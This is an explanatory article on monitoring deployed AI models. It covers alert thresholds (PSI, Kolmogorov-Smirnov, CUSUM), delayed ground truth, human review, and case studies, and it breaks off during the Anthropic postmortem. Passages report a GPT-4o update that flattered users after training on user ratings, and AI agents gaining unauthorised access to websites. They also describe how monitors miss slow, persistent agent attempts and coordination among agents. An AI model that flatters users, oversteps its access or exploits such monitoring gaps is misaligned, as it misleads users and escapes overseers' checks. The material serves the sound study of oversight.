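# Automated monitoring and human review of deployed AI models: what each misses and how to compare them

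## What do automated monitoring and human review each do?

Monitoring a machine learning model means watching it after it has gone into use to find out whether it still works as its operator intended. Developers test a model beforehand on data they have collected. Once the model is in use ("in production"), customers change their habits, suppliers alter data formats, and courts and regulators change what counts as a right answer. Ordinary software faults tend to be obvious, because a server stops or a page returns an error, but a model's failures can be harder to notice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026), a review of 94 academic and industry sources, points out that a system can stay online and return technically valid answers while their quality or fairness declines.

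Organisations look for such failures in two ways. In automated monitoring, software computes some quantity from the model's inputs or outputs and raises an alert when that quantity crosses a threshold set in advance. In human review, people read cases, logs and complaints and judge whether something has gone wrong. An expert reviewer knows the field and need not follow a preset rule. Both methods are meant to find anomalies, which are cases or patterns that somebody should investigate, whether or not they have been flagged. The boundary between the two methods has blurred because operators now also use language-model reviewers, which are software but read and judge cases as only people used to.

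### One claim, from input to response

A hypothetical insurer uses a model to decide 100,000 claims a month. One policyholder claims £2,400 for a burst pipe. The insurer's software gives the model the policy type, the sum claimed, the description of the damage and the customer's earlier claims. The model returns "decline" with a confidence of 0.62. The system then records the time, model version, inputs, decision and confidence in the audit log, which is the time-stamped record of what the system did, which alerts it raised and what people did about them.

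The monitoring software uses the entry in two ways. It checks the claim by itself, and since the insurer has told it to flag every refusal with a confidence below 0.65, this claim goes into a queue for a person to read. It also counts the claim towards a statistic over many cases, such as the share of claims declined that day. Suppose the share usually sits near 12% and the insurer has set a threshold of 15%. If the day ends at 16%, an alert goes to the engineers, and it concerns no claim in particular. (How people choose such limits, and the formulas behind them, come in the next section.)

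People also respond to the two differently. A claims handler opens the burst-pipe file, sees that the policy covers the damage, reverses the decision and records why. An engineer who receives the 16% alert has to search for a cause, and might find that a new web form has started sending amounts in pence instead of pounds.

Naveed and colleagues divide this chain into six stages: define, observe, detect, notify, analyse and respond. In their sources, software does most of the detecting and sends the alerts. People usually choose what to measure, often help set the thresholds, and do much of the investigating afterwards. Automated monitoring therefore depends on a good deal of human judgement made in advance. Somebody chose the 15% threshold before the day's claims arrived, and the software will apply it whether or not it still makes sense. Tracing a fault to its cause during the investigation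 was the most widely reported difficulty, mentioned in 31 sources.

### What sets a human review going

Human review covers several rather different activities, and the event that starts a review largely determines what it can find.

The review task most directly tied to the monitoring software is checking the cases it flags. Reviewers separate real faults from false alarms. This is an efficient use of their time if the software works well, but they learn only about cases it has already flagged.

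In a random audit, reviewers read cases drawn by chance from the whole month, including unflagged ones. Because the selection doesn't depend on the monitor's rules, the sample can include any kind of fault. But when faults are rare, it will contain few of them. If 0.7% of decisions are faulty, an audit of 1,000 claims will contain about seven faults on average.

An investigation after a complaint or incident starts with something that a customer, doctor or journalist, for example, has noticed, and works backwards through the records. It can expose a fault that nobody had thought to measure, but only if somebody notices a problem and reports it. A customer will not complain that the insurer paid an invalid claim, and even people who lose money seldom complain. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*, which covers health plans sold on the US public insurance marketplaces,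 reports that consumers appealed fewer than 1% of denied claims and that insurers upheld their original decision in 66% of the appeals. The people who appeal probably have the better cases, so these results don't imply that a third of all denials were wrong. The figures cover denials in general, not AI specifically, but any insurer that relied on appeals to find its model's errors would miss those that nobody appealed.

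### Counting what the monitor catches

The insurer is invented, so we can stipulate its true number of errors. Of the month's 100,000 decisions, 700 are faulty, meaning that the model declined a claim the policy covers or paid one it does not. The monitor flags 1,000 decisions, 300 of which are faulty.

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Unflagged | 400 | 98,600 | 99,000 |
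| Total | 700 | 99,300 | 100,000 |

(The number 700 appears twice by coincidence, once for all the faulty decisions and once for the sound decisions that the monitor flagged by mistake.)

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are anomalies, here 300 / 1,000, or 30%. Recall is the share of all anomalies that the monitor catches, here 300 / 700, or about 43%, so it misses 400. Reviewers spend more of their time on false alarms when precision is low, and more customers receive wrong decisions that nobody corrects when recall is low. A looser threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, because the extra flags catch more anomalies along with more sound decisions.

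Overall accuracy is close to useless here. The monitor classifies 98.9% of the 100,000 decisions correctly (it flags 300 faulty ones and leaves 98,600 sound ones alone), but software that never flagged anything would score 99.3%.

Precision and recall apply to human reviewers as well. The table assumes that the handler judges all 1,000 flagged files correctly. A real handler will miss some of the 300 faults and wrongly overturn some of the 700 sound decisions.

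### Drift

A month's table is a snapshot, and the conditions behind it move. Drift is a change after deployment in the model's inputs, or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, give standard definitions of both. Write x for the inputs and y for the correct output. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs p(x) changes while p(y | x), the chance of each correct output given the inputs, stays as it was. After a storm, the insurer might receive three times as many claims for roof damage, with the same rules deciding which are valid. In concept drift, p(y | x) changes while p(x) stays put. A court might rule that a standard policy covers damage from blocked drains, after which the same claims keep arriving but some of the old answers are wrong.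 (Dolin and colleagues also list label shift, a change in how common each correct output is, such as a seasonal rise in flu.)

Monitoring software can detect the storm from the claims alone, though the change may be harmless, since the model could be handling roof damage well. The court ruling is harder to detect because it doesn't change the claims. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) tested both kinds of change on a public dataset of about 590,000 card transactions, adding artificial drift and withholding the correct answers for simulated periods of 30 to 180 days. A combination of indicators that needed no correct answers detected the input drift in every monitoring window, but it did not detect concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. The paper is a single-author preprint and the drift was artificial, but the negative result hardly depends on the experiment,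 because a statistic computed from the inputs cannot respond to a change that doesn't affect them.

### Why an operator seldom has the full table

To find that sort of drift or fill in the table above, the insurer needs ground truth, the correct answer about each case. Some businesses get it almost at once. *Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (2020) gives the examples of internet advertising and time-series prediction, where the click or the next value arrives by itself. Many other uses better fit Dolin and colleagues' description of correct answers after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

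Solozobov calls the wait a "blind period". In card fraud it lasts days or weeks, until customers report payments they did not make. For insurance claims, Solozobov puts it at months to years but cites no source. If a claimant wins in court a year later, the ruling shows what the model should have decided, but the insurer may have replaced that model by then.

The insurer could get the answers sooner by paying experts to read the files. At an assumed ten minutes a file, reading all 100,000 decisions would take nearly 17,000 hours, a month's work for about a hundred people. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, a paper from Amazon, Marsigli (2026) lists tight budgets for such checking and extremely low error rates among the main constraints on monitoring in production. These constraints make each other worse. With 700 faults in 100,000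 decisions, a reader who picks files at random reads about 143 for every fault.

Fifteen of the sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed report trouble with ground truth that arrives late, never arrives, or disappears because of corrective action. Corrective action has this effect when the handler reverses the burst-pipe refusal. The customer then has no reason to appeal, so an insurer that counts its errors by successful appeals will not count this one.

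Organisations use a reference standard in place of ground truth. This is the best judgement they can get, such as the agreed opinion of two senior handlers. It may be wrong, and experienced people disagree about hard cases.

A real insurer that checks only its flagged cases can fill in the top row of the table with its reviewers' opinions, but it cannot split the 99,000 decisions in the row beneath. It can therefore calculate precision, which is 30%, but not recall. If the monitor had missed 4,000 faults instead of 400, the top row would be the same, but recall would be 7% instead of 43%. Checking only flagged cases and treating the result as representative of all decisions leads to an error called verification bias. The usual remedy is to sample the unflagged cases, which a later section explains.

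### What practitioners told NIST

The same gaps came up when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked people who run and study these systems. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March as NIST report AI 800-4, draws on three online workshops and a review of 87 papers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held the workshops in April and May 2025. One had 33 specialists from federal agencies, another had 26 people from universities, industry and civil society, and the largest had 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. (The report gives a total of over 250, although these counts add up to 216.) Staff drafted monitoring categories from an initial 23 papers, with some help from three language models, and participants in the largest workshop vetted the draft. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop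 statements by theme.

Six categories came out of this. The right-hand column applies each of them to the invented insurer.

| NIST category | What it asks | A failure in the claims example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Wrong refusals rise after a court ruling |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Claims pile up because a server is slow |
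| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and of high quality? | Customers cannot follow the reason for a refusal |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Fraudsters learn which wording gets a claim paid |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and directives? | Refusal letters leave out a notice that the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whole districts stop claiming for losses that their policies cover |

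Rao and colleagues discuss both thresholds and ground truth under functionality. They list setting performance baselines and thresholds as a gap, meaning an area with too little work or attention. Workshop participants wanted "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a correction or a review, and one complained that the plan was unclear once somebody had detected an anomaly. The report classes the lack of high-quality ground-truth data as a barrier, meaning a known obstacle to good monitoring. It bases that finding partly on Dolin and colleagues' sentence about delayed and costly answers, which they wrote about clinical prediction models, so the two works are not independent evidence. However, the workshop participants also raised the problem themselves.

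The report records concerns about both automated and human monitoring. Participants said that keeping a human in the loop is expensive and that human monitoring is hard to expand as fast as companies release new systems. They also asked how to combine human annotation with language models acting as judges. According to the report, the field has not settled how to balance and integrate automated and human-validated monitoring.

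These are opinions that were written down in notes, not recorded, and they don't measure how often either method fails. The published evidence on monitoring tools provides little of this information either. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation, and most of those are vendors' web pages. Another 24 report tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine report evaluations on a live system.

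## How does a fixed threshold raise an alarm?

The insurer's 15% limit on daily refusals is the simplest kind of threshold. Of the fault-detection methods in the review by Naveed and colleagues, comparing a number with a preset limit works with the widest range of data, and it remains common in systems built on language models. Monitors differ in the number they compute and in the reasoning, if any, behind the limit.

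### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) comes from banking, where lenders use it to check whether today's loan applicants still resemble the ones on whom they built a scoring model. It needs no ground truth. The software sorts a feature into bins, such as bands of claim size, and finds each bin's share of the cases in a reference period (q) and its share now (p). The index is a sum over the bins:

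PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p / q)

A bin whose share hasn't changed adds nothing. In every other bin, p − q and ln(p / q) have the same sign, so their product is positive, and a gain in one bin cannot cancel a loss in another.

Suppose the insurer used to receive half its claims through its website and half by telephone, and the website's share rises to 60%. The website bin adds (0.6 − 0.5) × ln(0.6 / 0.5), or 0.018, and the telephone bin adds (0.4 − 0.5) × ln(0.4 / 0.5), or 0.022, for a total of about 0.04. By custom, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, one between 0.1 and 0.25 a small change, and one above 0.25 a substantial change. The insurer therefore gets no alert, although 10,000 more claims a month now come through the website. The split would have to reach about 66/34 to pass 0.1 and 74/26 to pass 0.25.

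The cut-offs have little justification. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) attributes them to an earlier text by Lewis. Potgieter, van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, describe such cut-offs as arbitrary constants and add that the origins of the index itself are poorly documented. Yurdakul (2018), in *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, objects that people apply them without reference to how often they produce a false alarm or miss a real change. Minitab, a commercial statistics package, uses a different cut-off. Its guide, *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)*, calls two distributions "severely different" at 0.2, so a score of 0.22 is severe by Minitab's guide but a small change on Lewis's scale.

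Fixed cut-offs also ignore the number of cases. For small shifts, ln(p / q) is close to (p − q) / q, so the index is roughly Σ (p − q)² / q. Multiplied by the number of new cases, this is Pearson's chi-square statistic, whose distribution under chance alone is known. For a feature with ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.09 when the insurer computes it on 100 new claims, and pushes it past 0.1 roughly a third of the time. On 100,000 claims, the chance average is about 0.00009, so only a very large change reaches 0.1. Yurdakul and Naranjo have argued for replacing the customary cut-offs with critical values from the chi-square distribution, which take the number of cases into account.

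The formula breaks down when a bin is empty in only one of the two periods. If the insurer adds a new claim type, q is zero for that bin and a single claim makes the index infinite. Software can put a small constant in the empty bin, but the score then depends partly on that constant. In *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator*, Haas and Sibbald offer a related measure designed to be numerically stable.

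Recent guidance still uses the old cut-offs. Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy*, suggest an alert when the index exceeds 0.25 or when accuracy differs by more than 10% between patient groups. In the invented monthly log they use as an illustration, accuracy falls from 0.86 to 0.68 while the index peaks at 0.19, so the index threshold would never have triggered an alert.

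### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test

The index measures how far a distribution has moved, while a significance test measures how easily chance could have produced a difference that large. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is a common choice for a single continuous quantity, such as the sum claimed or a patient's blood pressure.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares last month's claims with this month's without grouping them into bins. For every possible sum, the software calculates the share of each month's claims at or below it. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 50% of last month's claims were for £1,000 or less, 49% of this month's are, and the gap is smaller at every other sum, the statistic is 0.01. The software then computes a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both months' claims came from the same distribution. An operator who tests "at the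 1% level" raises an alert when the p-value is below 0.01.

The gap needed for an alert shrinks as the samples grow. With n claims in each month, it is about 1.63 × √(2 / n) at the 1% level:

| Claims in each month | Gap that raises an alert |
|---|---|
| 100 | 23 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 7.3 percentage points |
| 100,000 | 0.73 percentage points |

At the insurer's volume, the one-point gap above has a p-value of about 1 in 10,000. Ordinary price inflation could cause a gap that size. The test is working correctly, because the distribution of claims has moved and a sample of 100,000 is big enough to distinguish a small movement from chance. But the p-value doesn't measure whether the movement harms anybody. Naveed and colleagues list this excessive sensitivity at production scale among the open problems in detecting drift.

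The insurer could test a smaller random sample, or ignore the p-value and raise an alert only when the gap exceeds, say, five points. Either way, somebody has to decide how large a shift is worth investigating. The PSI cut-offs depend on the same judgement, without a stated justification.

### Control charts

Both of those measures compare one block of cases with another, while a control chart follows a quantity through time. Factories used control charts long before anyone applied them to machine learning. In the oldest kind, the Shewhart chart, the operator estimates the quantity's normal average and standard deviation, then sets limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the average. Any point outside the limits raises an alert.

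Suppose the insurer's daily share of refusals averages 12%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points. Chance alone would produce nearly that much variation with about 3,300 decisions a day. The upper limit on a Shewhart chart would then be 13.8%. The insurer's actual threshold of 15% is five standard deviations above the average.

Now let the model become slightly too strict, so that refusals rise to 12.6% and stay there. That is 600 extra refusals a month, but on any one day the rise is no larger than ordinary variation. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is better at finding small changes that last, because it carries evidence forward from one day to the next. Each day the software updates a running total:

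S(today) = the larger of 0 and S(yesterday) + today's share − 12 − k

The allowance k is commonly half the shift the operator wants to detect, here 0.3 points. On normal days the total tends to fall back to zero. If the share is 12.6% every day, the total grows by 0.3 a day and reaches the alert limit of 3.0 on the tenth day.

Standard formulas give the average performance of each rule, assuming that days are independent and that the share follows a normal distribution:

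| Rule | Average time between false alarms | Average wait for an alert after the rise to 12.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Daily share above 15% | over 9,000 years | about 86 years |
| Daily share above 13.8% | about 2 years | 44 days |
| CUSUM, limit 3.0 | about 2.6 years | 10 days |
| CUSUM, limit 2.4 | about 11 months | 8 days |

In the last two rows, lowering the CUSUM limit from 3.0 to 2.4 shortens the delay in detecting a real problem by two days but more than doubles the rate of false alarms. The 15% threshold almost never produces a false alarm, but it is useless for detecting a small, lasting rise. The ordering changes for a sudden jump, since refusals that went straight to 15% would cross the 13.8% limit on the first day and the CUSUM limit of 3.0 on the second.

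Real refusals vary with weekdays and weather, so the insurer would probably get more false alarms than the table shows. One remedy is to adjust for the mix of cases. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues did this in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) for two commercial tools that look for abnormalities in chest X-rays. They ran the tools on stored images to simulate live use, and their chart results come from 898 X-rays at one NHS trust.

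For each X-ray, Luis and colleagues estimated from the patient's age and sex how likely the tool was to report a given finding. One chart accumulated evidence that the odds of a report had doubled, and another that they had halved. If a tool reports a finding in 10% of similar patients, doubled odds would mean about 18%. Each report then adds ln(0.18 / 0.10), or 0.6, to the first chart's total, and each X-ray without a report subtracts 0.1. No ready formula gives the limit for such a chart, so they simulated 5,000 histories in which nothing was wrong and chose the limit that about 5% of them crossed.

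Most findings stayed within the limits. Four charts signalled a change, including an increase in reports of an upper-lung opacity and a decrease in reports of calcium in the aortic arch. It remains unknown whether any of these changes was an error, because the charts track what the tools report and the study had no ground truth to compare it with.

### Many tests at once

Luis and colleagues did not adjust for the number of charts they ran, and they acknowledge that some of the four signals may be due to chance. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, about 80 charts would produce four signals even if nothing were wrong.

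False alarms add up quickly when the tests run every day. An operator who tests 200 features daily at the 1% level can expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 false alarms a day, or about 60 a month, even if no feature has changed. If the features were independent, at least one alert would arrive on 87% of days. Related features, such as a claim's size and its size relative to the policy limit, tend to cross their thresholds together, so the alerts come in clusters, though the average is still two a day.

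The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each feature then needs a p-value below 0.00005 to raise an alert, and false alarms fall to about one every 100 days. But real shifts must also be larger to raise an alert. For the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the required gap grows by about 41%.

A single real fault can also trigger many alerts. When the insurer's web form begins sending amounts in pence, every feature calculated from the amount changes on the same day, and an engineer may receive a dozen alerts about one mistake. Naveed and colleagues list two unsolved problems: merging alerts that share a cause, and reducing repeated and false alerts. They warn of alert fatigue, in which engineers who receive too many useless alerts start ignoring them.

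### Scoring one case at a time

A threshold can also apply to a single case, as the insurer's confidence limit of 0.65 does. Other monitors apply a threshold to a score for how serious or suspicious the case looks. The score may come from a classifier, which is a model trained on cases that people have judged, or from a language model given written instructions. For example, the instructions may be to read a refusal and the policy, then rate from 1 to 10 how likely the refusal is to be wrong.

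Suppose the insurer used a cut-off of 8 on such a scale to flag its 1,000 decisions, 300 of which were faulty. Lowering the cut-off to 6 might flag 4,000 decisions and catch 450 of the 700 faults. Recall would rise from 43% to 64%, but precision would fall from 30% to 11%, and at ten minutes a file the handlers would spend 500 more hours reading each month.

If the score is a reliable probability, the costs determine the cut-off. An £8 review is worth doing when the probability of a fault times the cost of missing it exceeds £8. If a missed fault costs £200, the insurer should flag every decision with a probability above 4%. But a language model's rating of 7 out of 10 does not mean a 70% probability of a fault. To estimate the probability at each rating, experts have to judge a sample of files that received it. Naveed and colleagues conclude that the evidence on how reliable language-model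 reviewers are across subjects and changing conditions is still weak. A new version of the language model may also score the same files differently, so the old cut-off would flag more or fewer cases even though the insurance model hasn't changed.

Many operators cannot quantify the harm of a missed fault, so they choose a cut-off that gives them a manageable number of cases to review. In the X-ray study, for example, Luis and colleagues scored each image by its distance from the average image and derived the cut-off from the 90th percentile of resampled scores. This procedure will flag a little under a tenth of the images it is calibrated on, whatever their quality, and it flagged 78 of the 898. Most of these had a real problem, such as a badly positioned patient, but the percentile determined how many were flagged, so 78 is not an estimate of how many images were bad.

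### Rules and an isolation forest on synthetic access logs

In *Adoption and Effectiveness of AI-Based Anomaly Detection for Cross-Provider Health Data Exchange*, Hoang (2026) compared fixed rules with a scoring method on synthetic logs of staff opening patients' electronic records in a simulated network of eight hospitals and clinics. Hoang planted five kinds of suspicious session: access from another provider without a referral, access long after discharge, access at odd hours by day staff, sessions of extreme length, and rapid repeated access to one record. The rules tested for the same five patterns and flagged a session if it matched any of them. The limit for access after discharge, for example, was 14 days.

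The study scored sessions with an isolation forest, which needs no examples of past misuse. The software built 100 random decision trees. At each branch, it divides the sessions at a random value within the range of a randomly chosen feature. It stops when each session is alone or the tree reaches a set depth. An unusual session tends to end up alone after few divisions. If a nurse opened a record at 2 a.m. from another hospital, weeks after the patient went home, that session would probably separate early, while a typical weekday session has many near neighbours and takes longer. The fewer divisions a session needs on average across the trees, the more anomalous its score, and a cut-off on the score determines which sessions to flag.

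Hoang's results section gives these figures for recall:

| Dataset | Rules | Isolation forest |
|---|---|---|
| 500 sessions, 99 anomalies | 0.00 | about 0.23 |
| 1,000 sessions, 200 anomalies, extra irrelevant features | about 0.48 | about 0.09 |

On the larger dataset, the forest raised 79% fewer alerts than the rules but missed about 91% of the anomalies.

These numbers deserve little weight, because the paper contradicts itself. The abstract reports a recall of 1.00 for the rules on the smaller dataset, but the results section reports 0.00. Hoang attributes the zero to access from other providers being rare in that dataset, but the rules tested for all five patterns that Hoang had planted, so a recall near 1 would be less surprising. On the larger dataset, Hoang set the forest's cut-off from the known share of anomalies, which a real hospital would not have. That share was a fifth, so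 the forest should have flagged roughly 200 of the 1,000 sessions, but its reported recall and precision imply that it flagged about 20.

A strict cut-off shortens the queue because it flags fewer sessions, so it also misses some anomalies. Hoang's single-author preprint used synthetic data, so it cannot establish how many anomalies a real hospital would miss. Hoang also did not test human reviewers, so the study doesn't show whether a privacy officer reading the same sessions would have caught more. Hoang proposes keeping the rules for coverage and using the forest to decide which flagged sessions people read first.

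### Thresholds that adapt

Of the 94 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues, 15 report trouble with alert quality and threshold setting. Nineteen offer an approach that addresses at least one aspect of the problem, but the reviewers still list a principled way of balancing sensitivity against false alarms as an open problem. Practitioners continue to complain of false and badly prioritised alerts. According to the review, adding monitors or making them more sensitive often creates more investigation without improving the response.

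Some of the 19 sources use adaptive thresholds, which the software recalculates as new data arrive. The insurer could, for example, replace its fixed 15% with the average of the past 30 days plus three standard deviations. A company with hundreds of models then does not have to set and revise each limit by hand. An adaptive threshold also adjusts to legitimate changes, such as a new product line with a higher normal rate of refusals, which would set off a fixed threshold every day until somebody changed it. Comparing data with the same month of earlier years can similarly account for seasonal changes.

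But the limit also adjusts to changes that signal a problem. Suppose refusals rise by 0.01 percentage points a day because the model is getting worse. After a year they have risen from 12% to nearly 16%. On any day, however, the share is expected to be only about 0.15 points above the average of the past 30 days, while the limit is 1.8 points above that average. The adaptive threshold would raise perhaps one alert in the year, and an engineer could easily dismiss it as a false alarm. Refusals would have crossed the old 15% threshold well before the year ended.

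Naveed and colleagues recommend that operators treat thresholds drawn from past data as provisional. They recommend first checking that the model, data pipeline and season are similar to those in the past data, then testing the threshold on a later period. They also caution that a well-adapted threshold doesn't show that the model is right, because that requires comparing its output with real outcomes or expert judgement.

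They advise recalibrating the threshold using the alerts that reviewers confirmed and dismissed, together with a sample of unflagged cases. Without the sample, each dismissed alert is a reason to flag fewer cases, and the calculation omits the faults missed because the threshold is too strict.

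## What have thresholds missed that people noticed?

Recalibrating a threshold cannot help when a failure does not change the measured quantity, or changes it by less than ordinary variation. This can happen in at least five ways. In documented cases, people responded to faults that did not show up in the available figures.

### Changes too small or too slow to cross the limit

An overall error rate can stay below its alert threshold even when a model starts failing badly for a small group. Suppose a model gets 5% of its cases wrong, and then a fault raises the error rate from 5% to 50% for only one group of customers, who make up 2% of its traffic. The overall rate rises to 5.9% (0.98 × 5% + 0.02 × 50%), so a team with a 6% threshold gets no alert.

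The same dilution affects the insurer's chart of the daily share of claims refused, which usually averages 12%. If the model started refusing half the claims from a rural district with 2% of the business, the share would average 12.8%. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, the 15% threshold would take nearly 30 years to raise an alert, the 13.8% limit about 24 days and the CUSUM about a week. Even if the model refused every claim from the district, the share would average less than 14%. But if it refused only half, a handler who works on that district's files would see about 33 refusals a day instead of eight.

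A moving baseline can hide slow change from the population stability index, just as it does from an adaptive threshold. Suppose the website's share of the insurer's claims, which rose from 50% to 60% in the earlier example, goes on rising by ten points a month:

| Month | Website / telephone | Index against the month before | Index against January |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 60 / 40 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
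| March | 70 / 30 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| April | 80 / 20 | 0.05 | 0.42 |

An operator who compares each month only with the one before can miss a gradual change. Here the population stability index from January to April is 0.42, far above the customary 0.25 for a substantial change, but the three month-to-month readings are all well under 0.1 and trigger no alert. The index grows roughly with the square of a shift, so when a change happens in three equal steps, each step scores about a ninth of the total. Comparing every month with January would have given a reading above 0.1 in March. Someone who remembers when half the customers telephoned could notice the change without the index.

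### Failures that leave the measured quantities alone

Concept drift can cause many errors without showing up on any monitoring chart. Suppose the insurer's model had been correctly refusing 1,000 claims a month for damage from blocked drains until a court ruled, as in the earlier example, that the policy covers such damage. Faulty decisions would rise overnight from 700 to 1,700 a month, while the share of refusals and the model's confidence stayed the same. A handler who had read the ruling could find the fault in a single file.

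Even research on old data, where the outcomes are known, may not measure changes in the relation between a model's inputs and those outcomes. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* examined a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration uses. The study identified changes in the algorithm's inputs, but lists as a limitation that it did not quantify how developments such as new technologies alter the relation between inputs and outcomes. It warns that such changes may drive drift.

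Sometimes nobody has defined a metric for the failure. For example, the insurer's refusal letters might start giving customers 14 days to appeal when the policy gives them 60. The decisions, amounts and confidence scores would all still be right. The only figure to change might be the number of appeals, which would fall, and a manager could easily read that as good news. Anyone who knew the policy and read one letter would spot the mistake.

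In other failures, every step is normal and only the sequence is wrong. Suppose the insurer automatically pays claims under £1,000. Over two months, a repair firm submits a dozen claims of £900 for a dozen policyholders, each with a photograph of the same stained ceiling. No single claim looks unusual. Software could find the pattern by comparing claims with one another, but 100,000 claims make about five billion pairs, so somebody has to decide in advance which features to match and over what period. A handler might recognise the ceiling, but only if they happened to review two of the claims.

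The problem also arises with AI agents, programs in which a language model takes a series of actions by itself. Chetan Arora, who teaches software and cybersecurity at Monash University, spoke to The Indian Express in October 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had gained unauthorised access to websites, including Australian and US government sites. In his judgement, which isn't based on a measured miss rate, current monitors are especially likely to miss slow, persistent attempts that are too undramatic to trigger an alert, and coordination that is visible only when agents are viewed as a group. He thinks monitors should treat it as a red flag when an agent is denied access and then tries another route.

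### The child-welfare scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call workers decide whether to "screen in" a report, which sends a social worker to visit the family. From August 2016, they saw a risk score between 1 and 20, which two models calculated from the family's records with public services. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied what the workers did when that score was wrong.

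The scores were wrong because live database queries returned zero for some of the models' inputs. Most displayed scores were still equal or close to the correct ones, but some were far too low and others too high. The researchers later recalculated the correct scores from the records, so they could compare what trained staff did with right and wrong scores in a live system. Introducing these errors deliberately for an experiment would have been unethical.

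The workers treated reports with the same displayed score differently, so they were not following it blindly. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The social workers' visits suggest that this was a good choice, because the social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated families in that range for services, compared with 15% of the others.

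Workers were less consistent at correcting scores that were too high. A report was labelled "mandatory" if the predicted risk that the child would be placed outside the home was high enough, and a worker then needed a supervisor's approval to screen it out. Workers screened in 66% of all reports with the label and 57% of those labelled by mistake. At lower scores, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no clear sign that workers recognised overestimates.

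These front-line workers noticed that particular families were at greater risk than their scores indicated, which is different from noticing a fault in the software. The paper says only that the fault was discovered some time after deployment, not who discovered it or how. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected it if the tool had shown the inputs behind each score.

The paper also doesn't report any monitoring alert. A threshold on the share of reports screened in, an obvious quantity to chart, would have been useless. That share stayed around 45% before and after the tool arrived, probably because the county investigates as many reports as it has resources for.

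The workers had advantages that reviewers of model outputs often lack. They had the caller's account, could open the family's records themselves, and had learned the job before the score existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not settle whether workers who started later would do as well.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) candidly explains how the update came to be released.

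Before a release, OpenAI runs a model on fixed sets of test questions and conducts an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. Experienced staff also spend time talking to the model, which the company informally calls a "vibe check". The update generally did well on the test questions, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some of the expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

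The testers' warning was vague. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and nobody explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have measured what bothered them. It launched the update on the strength of good figures, despite a few subjective doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from early usage, user feedback and other internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

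The figures may have been misleading as well as incomplete. In training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests use the same kind of rating. The company acknowledges that such feedback can favour agreeable answers. If so, training made the model more agreeable, which then raised its ratings in the tests. A minimum approval rating would then not have stopped the release, because the fault itself would have helped the model pass. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback.

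Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that he thought the biggest mistake was letting the results of automated evaluations and A/B tests override the testers' judgment, which seems an accurate description of the decision. But most of this case concerns a decision to release a model, so it is better evidence about the limits of chosen metrics than about alerts on a live system. The A/B tests also recorded what ordinary users preferred, so there were people on both sides of the disagreement.

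### Three bugs at Anthropic

Anthropic's case did involve a live service. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) concerns its Claude models, which gave worse answers for some users between August and early September of that year. Users noticed first. Their reports began in early August, but the company found them hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the reports had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs:

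| Bug | Start | What users got |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers configured for very long documents | 5 August | Worse answers, often several in a row |
| Misconfigured servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code |
| Faulty method of choosing the next word | 25–26 August | Answers in which the likeliest next word was sometimes unavailable |

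The routing bug is a good example of dilution. It affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, until a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share on 29 August. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.

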